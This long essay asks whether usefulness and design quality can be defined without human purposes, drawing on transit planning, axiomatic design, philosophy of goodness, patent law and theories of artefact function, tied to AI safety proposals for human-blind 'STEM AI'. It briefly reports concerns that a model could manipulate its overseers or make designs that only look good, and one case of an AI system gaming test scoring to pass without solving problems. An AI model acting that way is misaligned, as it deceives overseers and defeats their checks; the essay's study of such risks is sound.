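# Whether usefulness and design quality can be defined without reference to human purposes

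## What is being asked, and why does it matter for AI?

When people call a tool useful, a design good or a result important, they seem to be describing how it relates to someone's purposes. A key, for example, is useful to a person who wants to open the lock it fits, but not to most other people. Design theorists and philosophers of technology ask whether these qualities can be defined without reference to what people want. The question has also become a practical one in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm. Some AI safety researchers would like to build systems that know a great deal about physics, mathematics or engineering but nothing about people. If "useful" and "good" make sense only by reference to people's purposes, it is unclear how such a system could aim at anything useful or good.

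*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which engineers have built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad intellectual abilities, and want it to design a new city's mass transit system. They are not sure it is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on data for an invented city and then for some stranger ones. The designs look reasonable, and the system supplies arguments, metrics and other evidence in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the engineers should now trust it with the real city. To answer this, it would help to know what makes a transit design good.

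The facts about a city do not determine which bus network is best for it. Human Transit's *Basics*, a post by the transit consultant Jarrett Walker, describes a fictional town with its roads, homes and jobs, and a budget of 18 buses. To attract as many riders as possible, the planner should put all 18 on the few busy streets, where a bus then comes often, and leave some districts with no service. To give everyone a nearby stop, the planner should spread the same 18 over every street, but each route then runs so seldom that few people will wait for it. Both networks cost the same to operate, and Walker holds that "there is no technical answer" to how a city should balance the two goals. Des Moines has faced the same choice while rethinking its bus network under a 10% cut in service, as Walker explains in Strong Towns' *The Transit Tradeoff No City Can Escape*.

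If Walker is right, the goodness of a transit network is a purpose-relative quality, one that a thing has only in relation to some user's or maker's purpose. The alternative would be a purpose-free measure, a score that one can compute from the thing itself, or from the thing and the laws of nature, with no purpose among the inputs. The total length of the routes is such a measure, but it doesn't show how good the network is. Walker judges whether a system is useful enough to rely on by how much of the city a person can reach within a reasonable time. That test is closer to what people want from buses and names no particular destination, but it still depends on a traveller and an idea of what counts as reasonable.

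The pattern extends beyond public services. In *Introduction to Axiomatic Design*, a draft textbook chapter, Suh (1996) asks whether an ordinary refrigerator door on vertical hinges is a good design. People give conflicting answers, and some complain that the door is awkward for right-handed people. Suh says nobody can judge the door without knowing the design goals. It is a good design if it only has to give access to the food, but a poor one if it also has to keep energy use down, because warm air replaces the cold air each time someone opens it. Suh calls such goals functional requirements. They are the independent things a design must do, and designers usually derive them from what users need.

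### Systems without a model of people

A human model is any part of an AI system that represents what people want, believe, approve of or will do. A system can acquire one from people's ratings of its answers or from a large body of human writing. A human-blind system is built or trained to have no human model, though it may be highly capable in a technical domain.

The researchers who want such systems fear that a machine with a good psychological model of its overseers could manipulate them. They also fear that a machine that can predict what people approve of will produce designs that only look good, so a human inspector's approval would be weaker evidence that a design is good.

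*Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes an earlier proposal of this kind. Its "genie" is an AI whose builders prevent it from modelling minds beyond an approved level of detail, but which could still be extremely good with material objects and technology. The entry acknowledges that this restriction is very severe. One reader commented that people probably wouldn't accept such a large loss of effectiveness for safety.

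The version this report discusses most often is called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes training a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, then using transparency tools, methods for inspecting what happens inside a trained model, to make sure it is not reasoning about anything outside those subjects. Hubinger expects that without complex models of human behaviour the system would be far less able to trick people. In Hubinger's view, the restriction is not a full guarantee, because a model that reasons only about permitted subjects could still create other models that reason about forbidden ones.

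Hubinger grades every proposal partly on whether the finished system would do the work that people want advanced AI for. This is one of the biggest sticking points for STEM AI, because confining it to technical problems could greatly limit its uses. But Hubinger points out that solving purely technical problems, such as protein folding and nanotechnology, could bring huge economic gains and help cure major illnesses. The system could not help align later AI systems with human wishes, since its safety depends on never thinking about people. Its inventions might even make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer.

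Narrowing a system's abilities is still an active area of research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes limits on generality among the ways to avoid hazardous capabilities. Its example of a narrow system is AlphaFold, which is highly intelligent about protein folding, lacks autonomy and generality, and is easy to control. But AlphaFold answers one kind of question, which people had already decided was worth asking. If a system could work on any technical problem, somebody would have to decide repeatedly which problems were worth working on.

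### Turning useful tasks into specified ones

Kumar and Garrabrant want more work on AI without human models, and they are frank about the obstacles. Under the heading "Usefulness" they observe that a system with human models can draw directly on information about which behaviour people find useful. A system without them has no such source. Somebody must therefore transform useful tasks into well-specified, human-independent ones, and Kumar and Garrabrant allow only two candidates for the job: humans working alone, or systems that do not themselves model humans. (They add that even an abstract puzzle leaks a little information about the people who set it.)

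This work produces a specification, an explicit and checkable statement of what an output must satisfy, such as a theorem to prove or a load that a bridge must bear. In *A Deep Dive into Axiomatic Design*, Homay (2026) gives the example of a customer who needs to know the level in a tank at all times, with updates quick enough for monitoring and control. The designer turns this need into a functional requirement to measure the level continuously, within 10 to 50 milliseconds. An engineer or a machine can then test any proposed sensor against the requirement without knowing what is in the tank or why its level matters. Homay regards this translation from need to requirement as arguably the most critical step in design. The two axioms of Suh's theory, which are rules for judging and comparing designs, don't help with it because a designer can apply them only once the requirements exist.

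A specification can also be wrong. For example, a bridge can bear the load in its specification but stand where nobody wants to cross. Kumar and Garrabrant note that explicit specifications usually omit something people care about, and that it is hard to see how to automate turning a vague task into a correct specification without modelling humans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes specification, which defines the desired behaviour, from validation, which ensures that the specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society.

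Often nobody can write down the desired quality, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Passing a set of tests is a common proxy for working software. The same survey describes an AI system that looked for weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the intended problems.

Meeting a sound specification may not be enough to make the future better. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a machine that has mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, and they see no obvious route from there to a better future, even if everyone had access to the machine.

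### The objection, step by step

The practical difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to do the translation well without human models. A stronger objection is that the difficulty comes from the meaning of the words.

1. Usefulness, design quality and importance are purpose-relative qualities.
2. To pursue a purpose-relative quality, a system must represent whoever has the purpose.
3. A human-blind system may not represent people.
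4. So a human-blind system cannot pursue usefulness, design quality or importance.
5. So the judgment of these qualities must stay with people.

Cases like Walker's buses and Suh's door make step 1 attractive. Refuting it would require a measure that doesn't refer to human purposes but still agrees with people's considered judgments of quality across many such cases. Importance may need separate treatment, since a mathematician can call a theorem important without having a use for it in mind.

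Step 2 has support in the philosophy of engineering. In *Developing Plans of Use* (2003), Vermaas and Houkes argue that a designer's main product is a use plan, a sequence of actions with an object, meant to achieve a user's goal. The use plan for a hair dryer is to fetch it, plug it in, move it so that the warm air flows over the hair, switch it off and put it back. *Use Plans* (2020), a handbook chapter on the approach, gives effectiveness and efficiency as the main standards for evaluating such plans, and a plan can be effective only at reaching some goal. In Vermaas and Houkes's account, the designer wants to contribute to a user's goal and believes that a user who follows the plan will achieve it or something close to it. That belief depends on beliefs about the user's skills and the circumstances of use, so such a designer plainly has a human model. But the account is a rational reconstruction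 of what a designer should have believed for the work to make sense, and Vermaas and Houkes say that actual designing may be more erratic.

Worden (2026) makes a related demand in *AI and World Models*, out of concern for reliability. Worden argues that to interact with a user, an AI system needs an explicit and stable model of the common ground between them, meaning their shared understanding of the physical, social and mental worlds.

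Step 3 is true by definition. Step 5 follows from step 4 only if we also assume that somebody has to do the judging and that only people remain to do it. Step 5 points to a human filter, meaning people who choose what a system is asked to do and which of its outputs are kept and used. In the transit case, the filter would be the people who set the network's goals and those who accept or reject the finished plan.

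### Four questions that are easy to confuse

One question is what would make it true to call a transit network good. The statement may mean that the network attracts riders, that it reaches everyone, or that it strikes the balance between the two that its town has chosen.

Evidence that something is useful or well designed need not show what people want it for. A transit agency that wants riders, for example, can count them without knowing why they board. A quality might therefore depend entirely on human purposes even if the best evidence for it is a turnstile count.

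What does a system need in order to pursue the quality? Walker's firm encourages cities to adopt a fixed split of their transit resources, such as 60 percent for ridership and the rest for coverage. Given that split and a map of homes and jobs, an optimising program with no concept of a passenger might draw a respectable set of routes. The program could be described as pursuing either a good network or a proxy that people had prepared. Step 2 depends heavily on which description is right.

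Somebody had to choose the 60 percent, which raises the question of who should decide. A machine that predicted the town's choice perfectly would not gain the right to make it, and the town keeps that right even if it chooses badly. The "must" in step 5 could therefore be about what machines can do or about who is entitled to judge. The first four steps are relevant only to what machines can do.

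### Human purposes and other purposes

The phrase "without reference to human purposes" can be read in two ways, and New Caledonian crows illustrate the difference. They are the only non-human animals known to craft hooked tools in the wild. *Hook innovation boosts foraging efficiency in tool-using crows* (2018) reports that they get food several times faster with hooked tools than with non-hooked ones, whatever the material, the prey or the place they extract it from. In *New Caledonian crows keep ‘valuable’ hooked tools safer than basic non-hooked tools* (2021), Klump, St Clair and colleagues gave temporarily captive crows a choice between the two kinds and found that they strongly preferred hooked tools.

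A hooked stick is the better tool for a crow regardless of any human purpose, so usefulness without human purposes is easy to find. Usefulness without any purposes would mean that the stick was useful even if no creature had ever wanted anything. The experiments don't provide evidence for that, because they measure how well the stick serves a hungry bird.

This also limits the objection. A human-blind system cannot represent people, but its definition allows it to represent a crow's appetite, and nothing in steps 1 to 3 stops it from designing excellent tools for crows. Step 4 follows only where the purposes belong to people, as they do for the city's transit system and nearly everything else anyone would build such a system to produce.

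## What do we say of a thing when we call it useful or good?

A hooked stick is useful to a crow for getting at food. That sentence includes a thing, a user and a goal, but people usually leave out the user and the goal when they talk about their own tools. According to step 1 of the objection, usefulness and design quality depend on a purpose even when nobody mentions one. Philosophers have held versions of this view since Plato, mostly while arguing about other subjects.

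### Users, makers and onlookers

In *Republic*, Plato argues that the excellence of every implement, living thing and action depends solely on the use for which someone made it or nature adapted it. He makes this argument while attacking painters and poets. A painter, he says, can paint reins and a bit without knowing what makes them good. Even the cobbler and the smith who make them don't really know, and only the horseman does. For the same reason, a flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes respond well, and the maker obeys.

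Plato claims that a thing's excellence lies in how well it serves its use, and that its user is the one who knows how good it is. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Even if a flute's excellence lies entirely in how it serves players, an acoustics laboratory might learn to predict which flutes they will find responsive. The flute-maker is also relevant to the debate about AI, because he has only what Plato calls "right belief" about the flute's merits, which he gets by listening to the player, and that is enough to make good flutes.

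Aristotle, in *Politics*, uses the same idea to defend letting ordinary citizens elect magistrates and hold them to account. He considers the objection that only a doctor can judge a doctor. He replies partly that a crowd may judge better than its members do individually, and partly that in some arts the artist is not the best judge. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. Aristotle says this only of arts whose products an outsider can recognise, so his claim is narrower than Plato's. A householder soon notices a dark kitchen but may not notice a cracked foundation for years. Still, the surveyor who finds the crack calls it a defect because people intend to keep living there.

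Makers have purposes too, and Spinoza, in *Ethics*, begins with theirs. He thinks "perfect" originally meant finished. Someone who sees a half-built house, and knows that the builder is aiming at a house, will call the work imperfect. But someone who comes across a work unlike anything seen before, and has no idea what its maker intended, cannot tell whether it is perfect or not. (Theories of artefact function disagree about how much a close study of the object could reveal.)

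Spinoza also explains why people often judge things without asking about the maker. They form general ideas of houses and towers, come to prefer some types to others, and call perfect whatever matches the type they prefer. They judge natural things the same way, and when one doesn't match the type, they think Nature has failed, though Spinoza holds that Nature has no aims. This helps explain how a judgment can seem independent of human purposes. An inspector could measure how far a building departs from a standard house without considering anyone's wishes, even though somebody's preferences set the standard. As for "good", Spinoza says that the same music is good for a melancholy person, bad for a mourner, and neither for a deaf person.

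Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), asks why convenience pleases people who don't benefit from it. A man showing his house points out how well the rooms are placed and how little space the stairs and passages waste, and this pleases a visitor who will never live there. Hume attributes the visitor's pleasure to sympathy, by which he imaginatively shares the owner's interest. Hume says the same of tables, saddles and ploughs, and even of landscapes. He writes that a plain overgrown with furze may in itself be as beautiful as a hill covered with vines, but will never seem so to anyone who knows what each is worth.

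Hume comes closer than the others to step 2, the claim that pursuing such a quality requires representing the person who has the purpose. But he is explaining why an onlooker feels pleasure. A surveyor with no sympathy could measure the space lost in the stairs. Even if people need sympathy to admire a convenient house, a designer may not need it to draw one.

### Good is always a good something

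The modern discussion starts with Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956). Geach distinguishes predicative adjectives, which we can separate from their nouns, from attributive adjectives, which we can't. A red book is red and is a book. A big flea is a flea and an animal, but it isn't a big animal, so we can't separate "big" from "flea". Geach holds that "good" always works like "big". Suppose one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with keener sight can see that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. They couldn't learn that it is a good car by combining observations in this way, because nobody can see that an object is good before knowing what it is.

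The grammar alone makes goodness relative to a kind of thing, not to a purpose. Picking out a big flea, for example, requires knowing only the sizes of other fleas. Purposes matter only for kinds that people define by what they are for. Geach's example is the hygrometer, an instrument that measures humidity. He considers the suggestion that someone could understand "good hygrometer" without knowing what hygrometers are for, and replies that such a person doesn't really know what "hygrometer" means, only how to find out.

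The features that make a knife good would not make a stomach good, but Geach argues that this doesn't make "good" ambiguous. He compares it to "square of". Squaring doubles 2 and triples 3, yet "square of" has the same meaning for both numbers, and that meaning is neither "double of" nor "triple of". "Good" could likewise have one meaning that picks out different features in different kinds of thing. If so, looking for a single physical property that all good things share is a mistake, like looking for one number that you could multiply any number by to get its square.

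Geach was arguing against a group of Oxford philosophers who thought that calling something good is mainly a way of commending it. He points out that someone who cares nothing for cricket, but understands the game, can say what a good batting wicket is. And calling a man a good burglar doesn't commend him. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a system that judges things without reference to human purposes, because it means one can judge by a standard without sharing the aims behind it. But Geach's outsider still has to understand cricket, which is hard without knowing what batsmen are trying to do.

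R. M. Hare, the best known of those Oxford philosophers, replied to Geach in 1957. Knowles (2022), in *Geach's "Good" and "Bad", Attributive After All*, quotes Hare agreeing that "good" is attributive. They disagreed about what else the word does, and part of the dispute concerned functional words, which nobody can fully explain without saying what the thing is for. "Knife" and "hygrometer" are functional words, so the noun itself supplies a standard. "Man" is not, and Hare thought that a speaker who calls someone a good man has to supply a standard and is recommending it. Geach admits that the step from "man" to "good man" is much harder than the step from "knife" to "good knife". Knowles sides with Geach, arguing that "good" keeps one meaning while the properties that make things good vary.

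For tools the disagreement hardly matters, because on either view a hygrometer's goodness depends on what hygrometers are for. It matters more for the vague nouns people use when they ask for something new. Geach says that "event" is too empty a word to set a standard of goodness. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism, but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. "Design", "result" and "invention" are nearly as empty. Even a functional noun like "door" may not settle the standard, since it leaves open whether Suh's refrigerator door has to save energy.

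### Why a poor knife can be useful

In *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished several uses of "good", including the goodness of tools, skilled people, bodily organs, useful things and pleasant things. Wiggins (2009) argues that these varieties are ordered around a central case, the faring well of a living being. For the present question, the important distinction is between a good tool and a useful thing, which people easily confuse.

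In the chapter *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, von Wright says that a good knife is good at serving some purpose that belongs to knives as a kind. Nothing counts as a knife unless it can serve such a purpose. Usefulness, the subject of the chapter *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, doesn't require a purpose of that sort. A thing is useful if it helps somebody towards some end, so even a poor knife can be useful. A knife with a thick, heavy handle can drive in nails, for example. That makes it useful to someone who has nails and no hammer, but it doesn't make it a good knife or a good hammer.

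The words also differ in how they grade things. Calling something useful usually means that it meets some minimum, whereas "good" implies a ranking. If two medicines both work, the weaker one still helps the patient. But if two knives can both carve meat, the better one may still be a poor carving knife. This difference affects what a designer can promise. A manufacturer can write down the standard for a good carving knife before anyone buys one, but whether the knife is useful depends on the buyer having something to carve.

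Von Wright then asks why a sharper knife should be a better one. Suppose a man carving meat wants his slices as smooth as possible. The link between sharpness and smoothness is causal, so he could test it, and it may be false for some materials. The link between smoothness and being better is logical, but it holds only because he wants smooth slices. His purpose is to carve, and von Wright calls the way he wants the carving to turn out the "subjective setting" of that purpose. In von Wright's view, nobody can make sense of "this is a good knife" without some such setting.

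If that is right, a judgment of quality has two parts, and a human-blind system could do one of them extremely well. It could learn everything about blades, meat and the texture of slices, but it could not learn from this that anyone wants smooth slices. Somebody would have to supply that setting, which takes one sentence here. It took much more in Walker's town, where people had to decide how to trade ridership against coverage before anyone could call a bus network good.

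The verdict depends on the setting, but it isn't a matter of taste. If the sharper knife tears the meat, the man who called it better was mistaken. Von Wright contrasts him with someone who prefers a knife because it belonged to his grandfather, who can't be mistaken but isn't judging the knife as a tool. According to von Wright, a shopper who admits that one knife is better but buys the cheaper one is choosing for a larger set of purposes, which includes everything else the money has to pay for.

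### Filling in the places

In matters of usefulness, von Wright thinks we must be content with rough generalisations: in circumstances C, a thing X will help or hinder most people who are pursuing an end E. If we give the particular user a place as well, the full statement reads:

*X is useful to user U, for goal G, in circumstances C.*

A reasonable test of whether X is useful is whether a user U, in circumstances C, is more likely to reach a goal G with X than without it. X may help U make progress toward the goal, as a ladder helps someone pick apples, or prevent a setback, as a lock helps someone keep a bicycle. The circumstances include what U could use instead, so X can become less useful when something better becomes available.

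The table starts from one case and changes one place at a time. It adapts von Wright's examples of the carving knife and of the man whose small hands suit a small handle.

| What changes | The case | The verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A cook with small hands has a sharp knife with a small handle, and wants smooth slices from a tender roast | Useful |
| The thing | The knife is blunt | Little use, because it tears the meat |
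| The user | The cook has large hands | Less useful, because the handle is awkward to grip |
| The goal | The cook wants to cut open the pages of a book | Sharpness is no advantage, and a paper-knife does it better |
| The circumstances | The roast is frozen solid | No use until the meat thaws |

The knife is the same in the last three rows as in the first. A score computed from the knife alone would therefore be the same in all four, even though the verdict differs. Adding the laws of nature to the computation doesn't help, since they don't change between rows either. This is the simplest argument for step 1, and it doesn't depend on any theory of what words mean.

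The three rows are not equally hard for a human-blind system, however. Adding the temperature of the meat and the size of the cook's hand to the inputs would take care of two of them. Hand size is a fact about a person's body, so a system can use it without having a human model. Only the change of goal requires a purpose among the inputs. (In practice, many differences between users are psychological. A tool that needs careful reading of a manual is useful to some owners and useless to others.)

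The argument shows that no score computed from the thing alone can give the right verdict for each user and goal. But it does not rule out a summary over many users and goals, such as the number of different goals the thing would help with. People who call string useful, without saying for whom or for what, probably mean something like this.

### Good knives without users, good roots without people

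A good knife would still be a good knife if its owner never used it, and perhaps if every human being had disappeared. So being a good knife doesn't require a particular user, but it does require the purposes that make something a knife. What people want to cut even determines how finely they divide knives into kinds. If a knife carves mutton well and pork badly, von Wright is willing to call it a good mutton-knife and a poor pork-knife, and to treat these as two kinds of knife.

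This exception helps the supporters of human-blind systems a little. The purposes of familiar tools have been public for so long that engineers can write them into standards, which a machine could then apply without information about who will use the tool. A really new invention, like Spinoza's unknown work, has no such standard.

Philippa Foot gives a harder example in *Natural Goodness* (2001), where she argues that an oak has good roots if they are deep and sturdy, whether or not anyone has a use for the oak. She takes the standard from the way oaks live, starting with general truths about how a species feeds itself, grows, protects itself and reproduces. On her account, an individual is defective if it lacks something that plays a part in that life, as an oak does if its roots are too weak to hold it up. A bird that lacks its species' usual patch of colour on the head is not defective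 if the patch makes no difference to how those birds live.

Geach had made a similar point, that calling a man's stomach good does not report the opinion of people who judge stomachs. Von Wright agrees that plants and animals have a good of their own, because they have a life. A car has one only figuratively, so oil is "good for the car" in the sense that it keeps the car fit to serve its owner. But von Wright explains what makes a human organ bad by appealing to pain and frustrated wants, and that explanation can't be extended to oaks, which as far as anyone knows have neither. Foot has to explain such defects by appealing to the life of the species instead of to wants.

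Her example shows that goodness doesn't always depend on human purposes. Whether it also shows that goodness can exist without any purposes depends on what counts as a purpose. Spinoza defines an end as a desire, and an oak has no desires, so on his definition the roots would be good without serving an end. If survival and reproduction count as the oak's purposes, then the roots do serve a purpose, though not one that anybody has in mind.

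Either way, the example helps little with bridges and bus networks. A human-blind system with enough botanical data might work out which roots are good for an oak, but a bridge has no life of its own from which to derive a standard. What is good for the oak may also be bad for the person whose drains lie beneath it. Step 1 should therefore be limited to useful things and most of what people design, where it looks right. It is false as a claim about everything that people call good.

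### Useful enough for a patent

US patent law has had to decide in practice what counts as useful, because the statute grants patents only for inventions that are "new and useful". At first, judges required very little. In *Lowell v. Lewis* (1817), a dispute over a pump, Justice Joseph Story held that an invention was useful enough if it was not frivolous or harmful to society. He reasoned that how useful it was mattered to the patent's owner but not to the public, who would ignore an invention of little use.

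The Supreme Court set a stricter standard of usefulness for patents in *Brenner v. Manson* (1966). Andrew Manson, a chemist, had applied for a patent on a new way of making a known steroid. The Patent Office turned him down because he had not shown that the steroid was good for anything. He pointed to research in which a closely related compound had inhibited tumours in mice. The Court sided with the Patent Office, holding that it was not enough that the process produced what Manson intended, or that scientists were investigating compounds of the same class. Justice Fortas wrote for the majority that a patent "is not a hunting license". The majority required a specific benefit in a form already available, because a patent granted any earlier might close off a field whose extent nobody yet knew.

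Justice Harlan dissented on this point. He argued that chemists build on one another's discoveries, so a process with no commercial use may help someone else take the next step towards a product that has one. The justices could agree on the chemistry and still disagree about the patent, because the question was which users and goals should count. Harlan would have counted other chemists and their next experiments, while the majority required a benefit that already existed outside the laboratory.

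The same disagreement arose again in *In re Fisher* (2005), before the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals. The applicants claimed five short DNA sequences from maize, fragments of genes whose functions they did not know. They listed seven uses, including mapping the maize genome and measuring the activity of genes. The majority said that any fragment of a maize gene could do these things, so the uses were not specific to the five claimed. It also said that none of the uses had yet led to a real benefit. Judge Rader, in dissent, compared the fragments to a microscope, which also takes a researcher only one step closer to an answer. The majority thought a microscope was different because it immediately shows the structure of whatever is under it, whereas a fragment could detect only genetic material that matched its own.

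Patent examiners now look for a utility that is specific, substantial and credible. A use is specific if it belongs to the claimed invention rather than to a broad class of things, substantial if it is a use in the real world, and credible if a person with ordinary skill in the field would believe it. Applicants normally have to state the use, unless a skilled person would see it at once.

The US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners also rules out throwaway uses, such as using a complicated invention as landfill. Without that rule, the requirement that an invention be useful would exclude almost nothing, because nearly any solid object could help someone fill a hole. Research can still count as a use. A gas chromatograph, which separates the components of a mixture, qualifies because chemists use it to analyse other substances. A new compound doesn't qualify if its only proposed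 use is as an object of study.

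## Can an object's function be read off the object?

Nobody knows what Roman dodecahedra were for. These hollow copper-alloy objects from the second to the fourth centuries AD have twelve five-sided faces, a round hole in each face and a knob at every corner. According to Scientific American's *Why Did Ancient Romans Make this Baffling Metal Dodecahedron?*, about 130 have been found, mostly in northern Europe and Britain and none in Italy, and they appear in no known Roman text or picture. In 2023 a local archaeology group found an undamaged one, about 8 centimetres across, at Norton Disney in Lincolnshire. Researchers have scanned it in three dimensions and found that the metal is roughly 75% copper, 18% lead and 7% tin, but this has not established its function. Suggestions include a religious object, a knitting tool, a measuring instrument, a stress toy and a showpiece for a master craftsman.

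Even so, one can say a little about how well the object is designed. Whoever cast it was very skilled, and the holes would make it useless as a cup. One can also suppose a purpose and test how well the object serves it. Lamb (2026), in *A Functional Reassessment of Roman Dodecahedra*, supposed that officials used dodecahedra to shape wax seals around knotted cords, and tried this with 3D-printed replicas. Seals made by hand were uneven, while those made with a replica had a controlled thickness and a raised centre that could take a stamp. The knobs acted as spacers that kept the wax from being squashed flat, and the largest holes let a finger push the wax out. Lamb concludes that shaping wax is a plausible function, but not that it was the only one or the one the makers intended.

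Dodecahedra have no standard size, which the Norton Disney group takes as evidence that they weren't used for measuring, according to Popular Science's *Ancient, mysterious 12-sided object still baffles archeologists*. Lamb suggests that the differences let people recognise which office a piece of wax came from. The variation would be a serious defect in a measuring instrument but an advantage in a mark of origin, and no further measurement of the bronze could show which it is. The Norton Disney group also argues that such a costly object can't have had a mundane purpose, because a cheaper material would have done the same job. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on Romans not wanting to waste bronze.

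Philosophers have proposed several theories of what gives an object one function rather than another, and they test these theories on awkward cases. A good theory should distinguish an object's proper function from its accidental uses and allow a broken object to keep its function. It should also require some physical support for the claim that an object has a given function, and it should assign functions to new inventions.

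### What somebody meant it to do

The simplest theory is that functions come from intentions. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, sets out the condition that philosophers of this kind accept, which is roughly:

*x has the function F if and only if somebody designs, makes or uses x intending it to do F.*

Defining an object's function by what people intend it to do works well for inventions. The first zipper had the function of joining two edges of cloth, and its inventor could have said the same of an earlier prototype that didn't work. The definition also covers amulets, whose function is to ward off the evil eye even though they can't.

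But the condition makes functions too easy to acquire. Someone who knocks in a nail with the heel of a shoe intends the shoe to act as a hammer, so the shoe gains that function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* notes that intentional theories therefore struggle to distinguish proper functions from other uses, unless they can find a difference in the intentions themselves. Vermaas and Houkes give the example of an engineer who designs a laser-guided saw hoping to prove her skill and win her company market share, purposes that aren't functions of the saw.

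The condition also does not require the object's physical structure to support its intended function. In *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, De Ridder (2006) imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The intention is sincere, but the result is not a spacecraft.

An investigator who accepted this theory would need to know what the maker or user had in mind. The object could provide clues, but its function would depend on a fact about a person.

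### What it contributes to

Cummins, in *Functional analysis* (1975), leaves intentions out. Cummins argues that we talk about functions in order to explain what a larger system can do. We explain how blood circulates, for example, partly by saying that the heart pumps it. The paper *Dispositionalism and dysfunction* gives Cummins's formal definition, which in simpler words is:

*x functions as an F-er in system S, relative to an analysis A of S's capacity to do G, if and only if x can do F in S, and A adequately explains S's capacity to do G partly by x's capacity to do F.*

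This is the most promising theory for a system that must identify functions without reference to human purposes. Once an investigator has chosen what to analyze and which of its capacities to explain, the functions of its parts depend only on physical facts. A dinner plate under a potted plant functions as a saucer, and one can establish this without asking who put it there or why.

The difficulty is choosing the capacity. Cummins made a similar point against the earlier philosophers Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, who had identified a thing's function with its contribution to some special condition or activity of the system that contains it. Any effect the thing has will contribute to some activity of the system. The heart's noise, for instance, keeps the circulatory system from being silent. Hempel had suggested proper working order as the relevant condition, but Cummins replied that deciding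 what counts as "working", at least for a tool, means deciding what its function is. If we then explain the function of a part by the function of the whole, we need a still larger system to explain the whole's function, and so on.

Cummins avoids this regress by making functions relative to whatever capacity we want to explain. Biologists can ask how a pigeon's wings enable it to fly even if flying no longer helps pigeons survive. That is enough for scientific explanation, but less helpful for judging a design. A saw contributes to a workshop's capacity to produce planks and also to its capacity to fill up with sawdust. Both analyses could be correct, and nothing in the physics makes the first more important.

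The definition also has trouble with malfunction, because it requires that x can do F. Artiga points out that a part that contributes nothing has no function on this view, so it can't malfunction. A laptop's jammed fan would have no cooling function, even though its failure to cool the laptop is what is wrong with it.

### Why people kept making it

Larry Wright's theory, first published in 1973, instead bases an object's function on its past. Godfrey-Smith, in *Functions*, praises the brevity of Wright's formula. In effect, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. A saw is in the workshop because it cuts, not because it makes sawdust, so its function is to cut. Cummins objected that this "because" needed as much explanation as the word "function" did.

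Ruth Millikan, who published her theory in 1984, explains it through a history of copying. Her main condition is roughly:

*x has the proper function F if x is a copy of earlier items that did F, partly because of the features copied, and x exists because they did F.*

Defining an object's function by its history handles proper use and malfunction well. Plates are for holding food, even if many are used under plants, because people kept making plates to hold food as earlier ones had. A can opener too bent to work is still for opening cans, since it descends from can openers that worked.

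Two objects could therefore be physically identical and have different functions. If one Roman workshop copied dodecahedra because they shaped wax well, and another because children liked them, the first would have made tools and the second toys. To tell which a dodecahedron was, an investigator would need to know what the earlier ones did and which of those effects led to more copies.

With artefacts, people do the copying. Artiga mentions projectile points, which people seem to have kept making because the points killed animals. The philosopher Beth Preston uses Millikan's main condition but resists basing functions on intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that intentions are themselves products of a material culture, so people intend to make plates only where plates already exist. She may well be right about where intentions come from, but the claim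 that people copied plates for holding food, and not for the noise they make when they break, is still about people's choices. A record of which designs people kept making might sometimes be enough to support that claim, without any account of their reasons.

Millikan's main condition gives no function to the first zipper, because it was not a copy of anything that had joined cloth in the same way. She therefore also allows an item to get its function from whatever produced it. An intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends, so a completely new kind of can opener inherits its function from the inventor's intention to open cans. The functions of new inventions thus still depend on intentions, and new inventions are just what people would want from a highly capable technical system.

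The intention might not have to be human, since Millikan refers only to a prior "device". If an AI system can have goals in the relevant sense, its inventions could have functions derived from those goals, even if people had no use for the inventions.

### Use plans and the ICE theory

Houkes and Vermaas call their theory ICE because it combines intention, causal role and evolution, their term for history. It rests on their idea of a use plan, a plan for using an object to reach a goal. One object can belong to several use plans. A hair dryer can dry hair or heat a surface, and people can also dry their hair with a towel.

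In Vermaas and Houkes's reconstruction, someone can use a hair dryer without ever thinking about its function. He starts with wet hair and the goal of drying it. He believes that a certain plan will work, that the circumstances are right (there is electricity, for instance) and that he has the necessary skills. He carries out the plan and compares the result with his goal. If his hair is still wet, he can carry on, reach for a towel or give up.

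The designer may have to replace the user's goal with the nearest one that is consistent and achievable. She then works out a plan for reaching it and what an object must be able to do to play its part in that plan. She describes the object and how to manufacture it, and checks that the description fits the plan. She also has to communicate the plan. Vermaas and Houkes point out that when an airport installs explosive detectors, someone has to train the staff to operate them as well as tell them what the detectors are for. They allow that simple household products may be an exception, since their shape can show people how to use them. Finally, the designer observes what some users do and compares the outcome with the goal. If the two don't match, she may revise the plan, the object or her explanation.

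The theory itself is about when somebody is justified in saying that a thing has a function. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, give a concise version. In plainer words, a person justifiably ascribes the function F to x, relative to a use plan and some body of evidence, if and only if:

- **I:** the person believes that x can do F, and that the plan achieves its goals partly because of this;
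- **C:** the person can justify these beliefs from the evidence;
- **E:** the person has communicated the plan and these beliefs to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds them.

The evidence can be a full engineering analysis or, for an ordinary buyer, the writing on the box.

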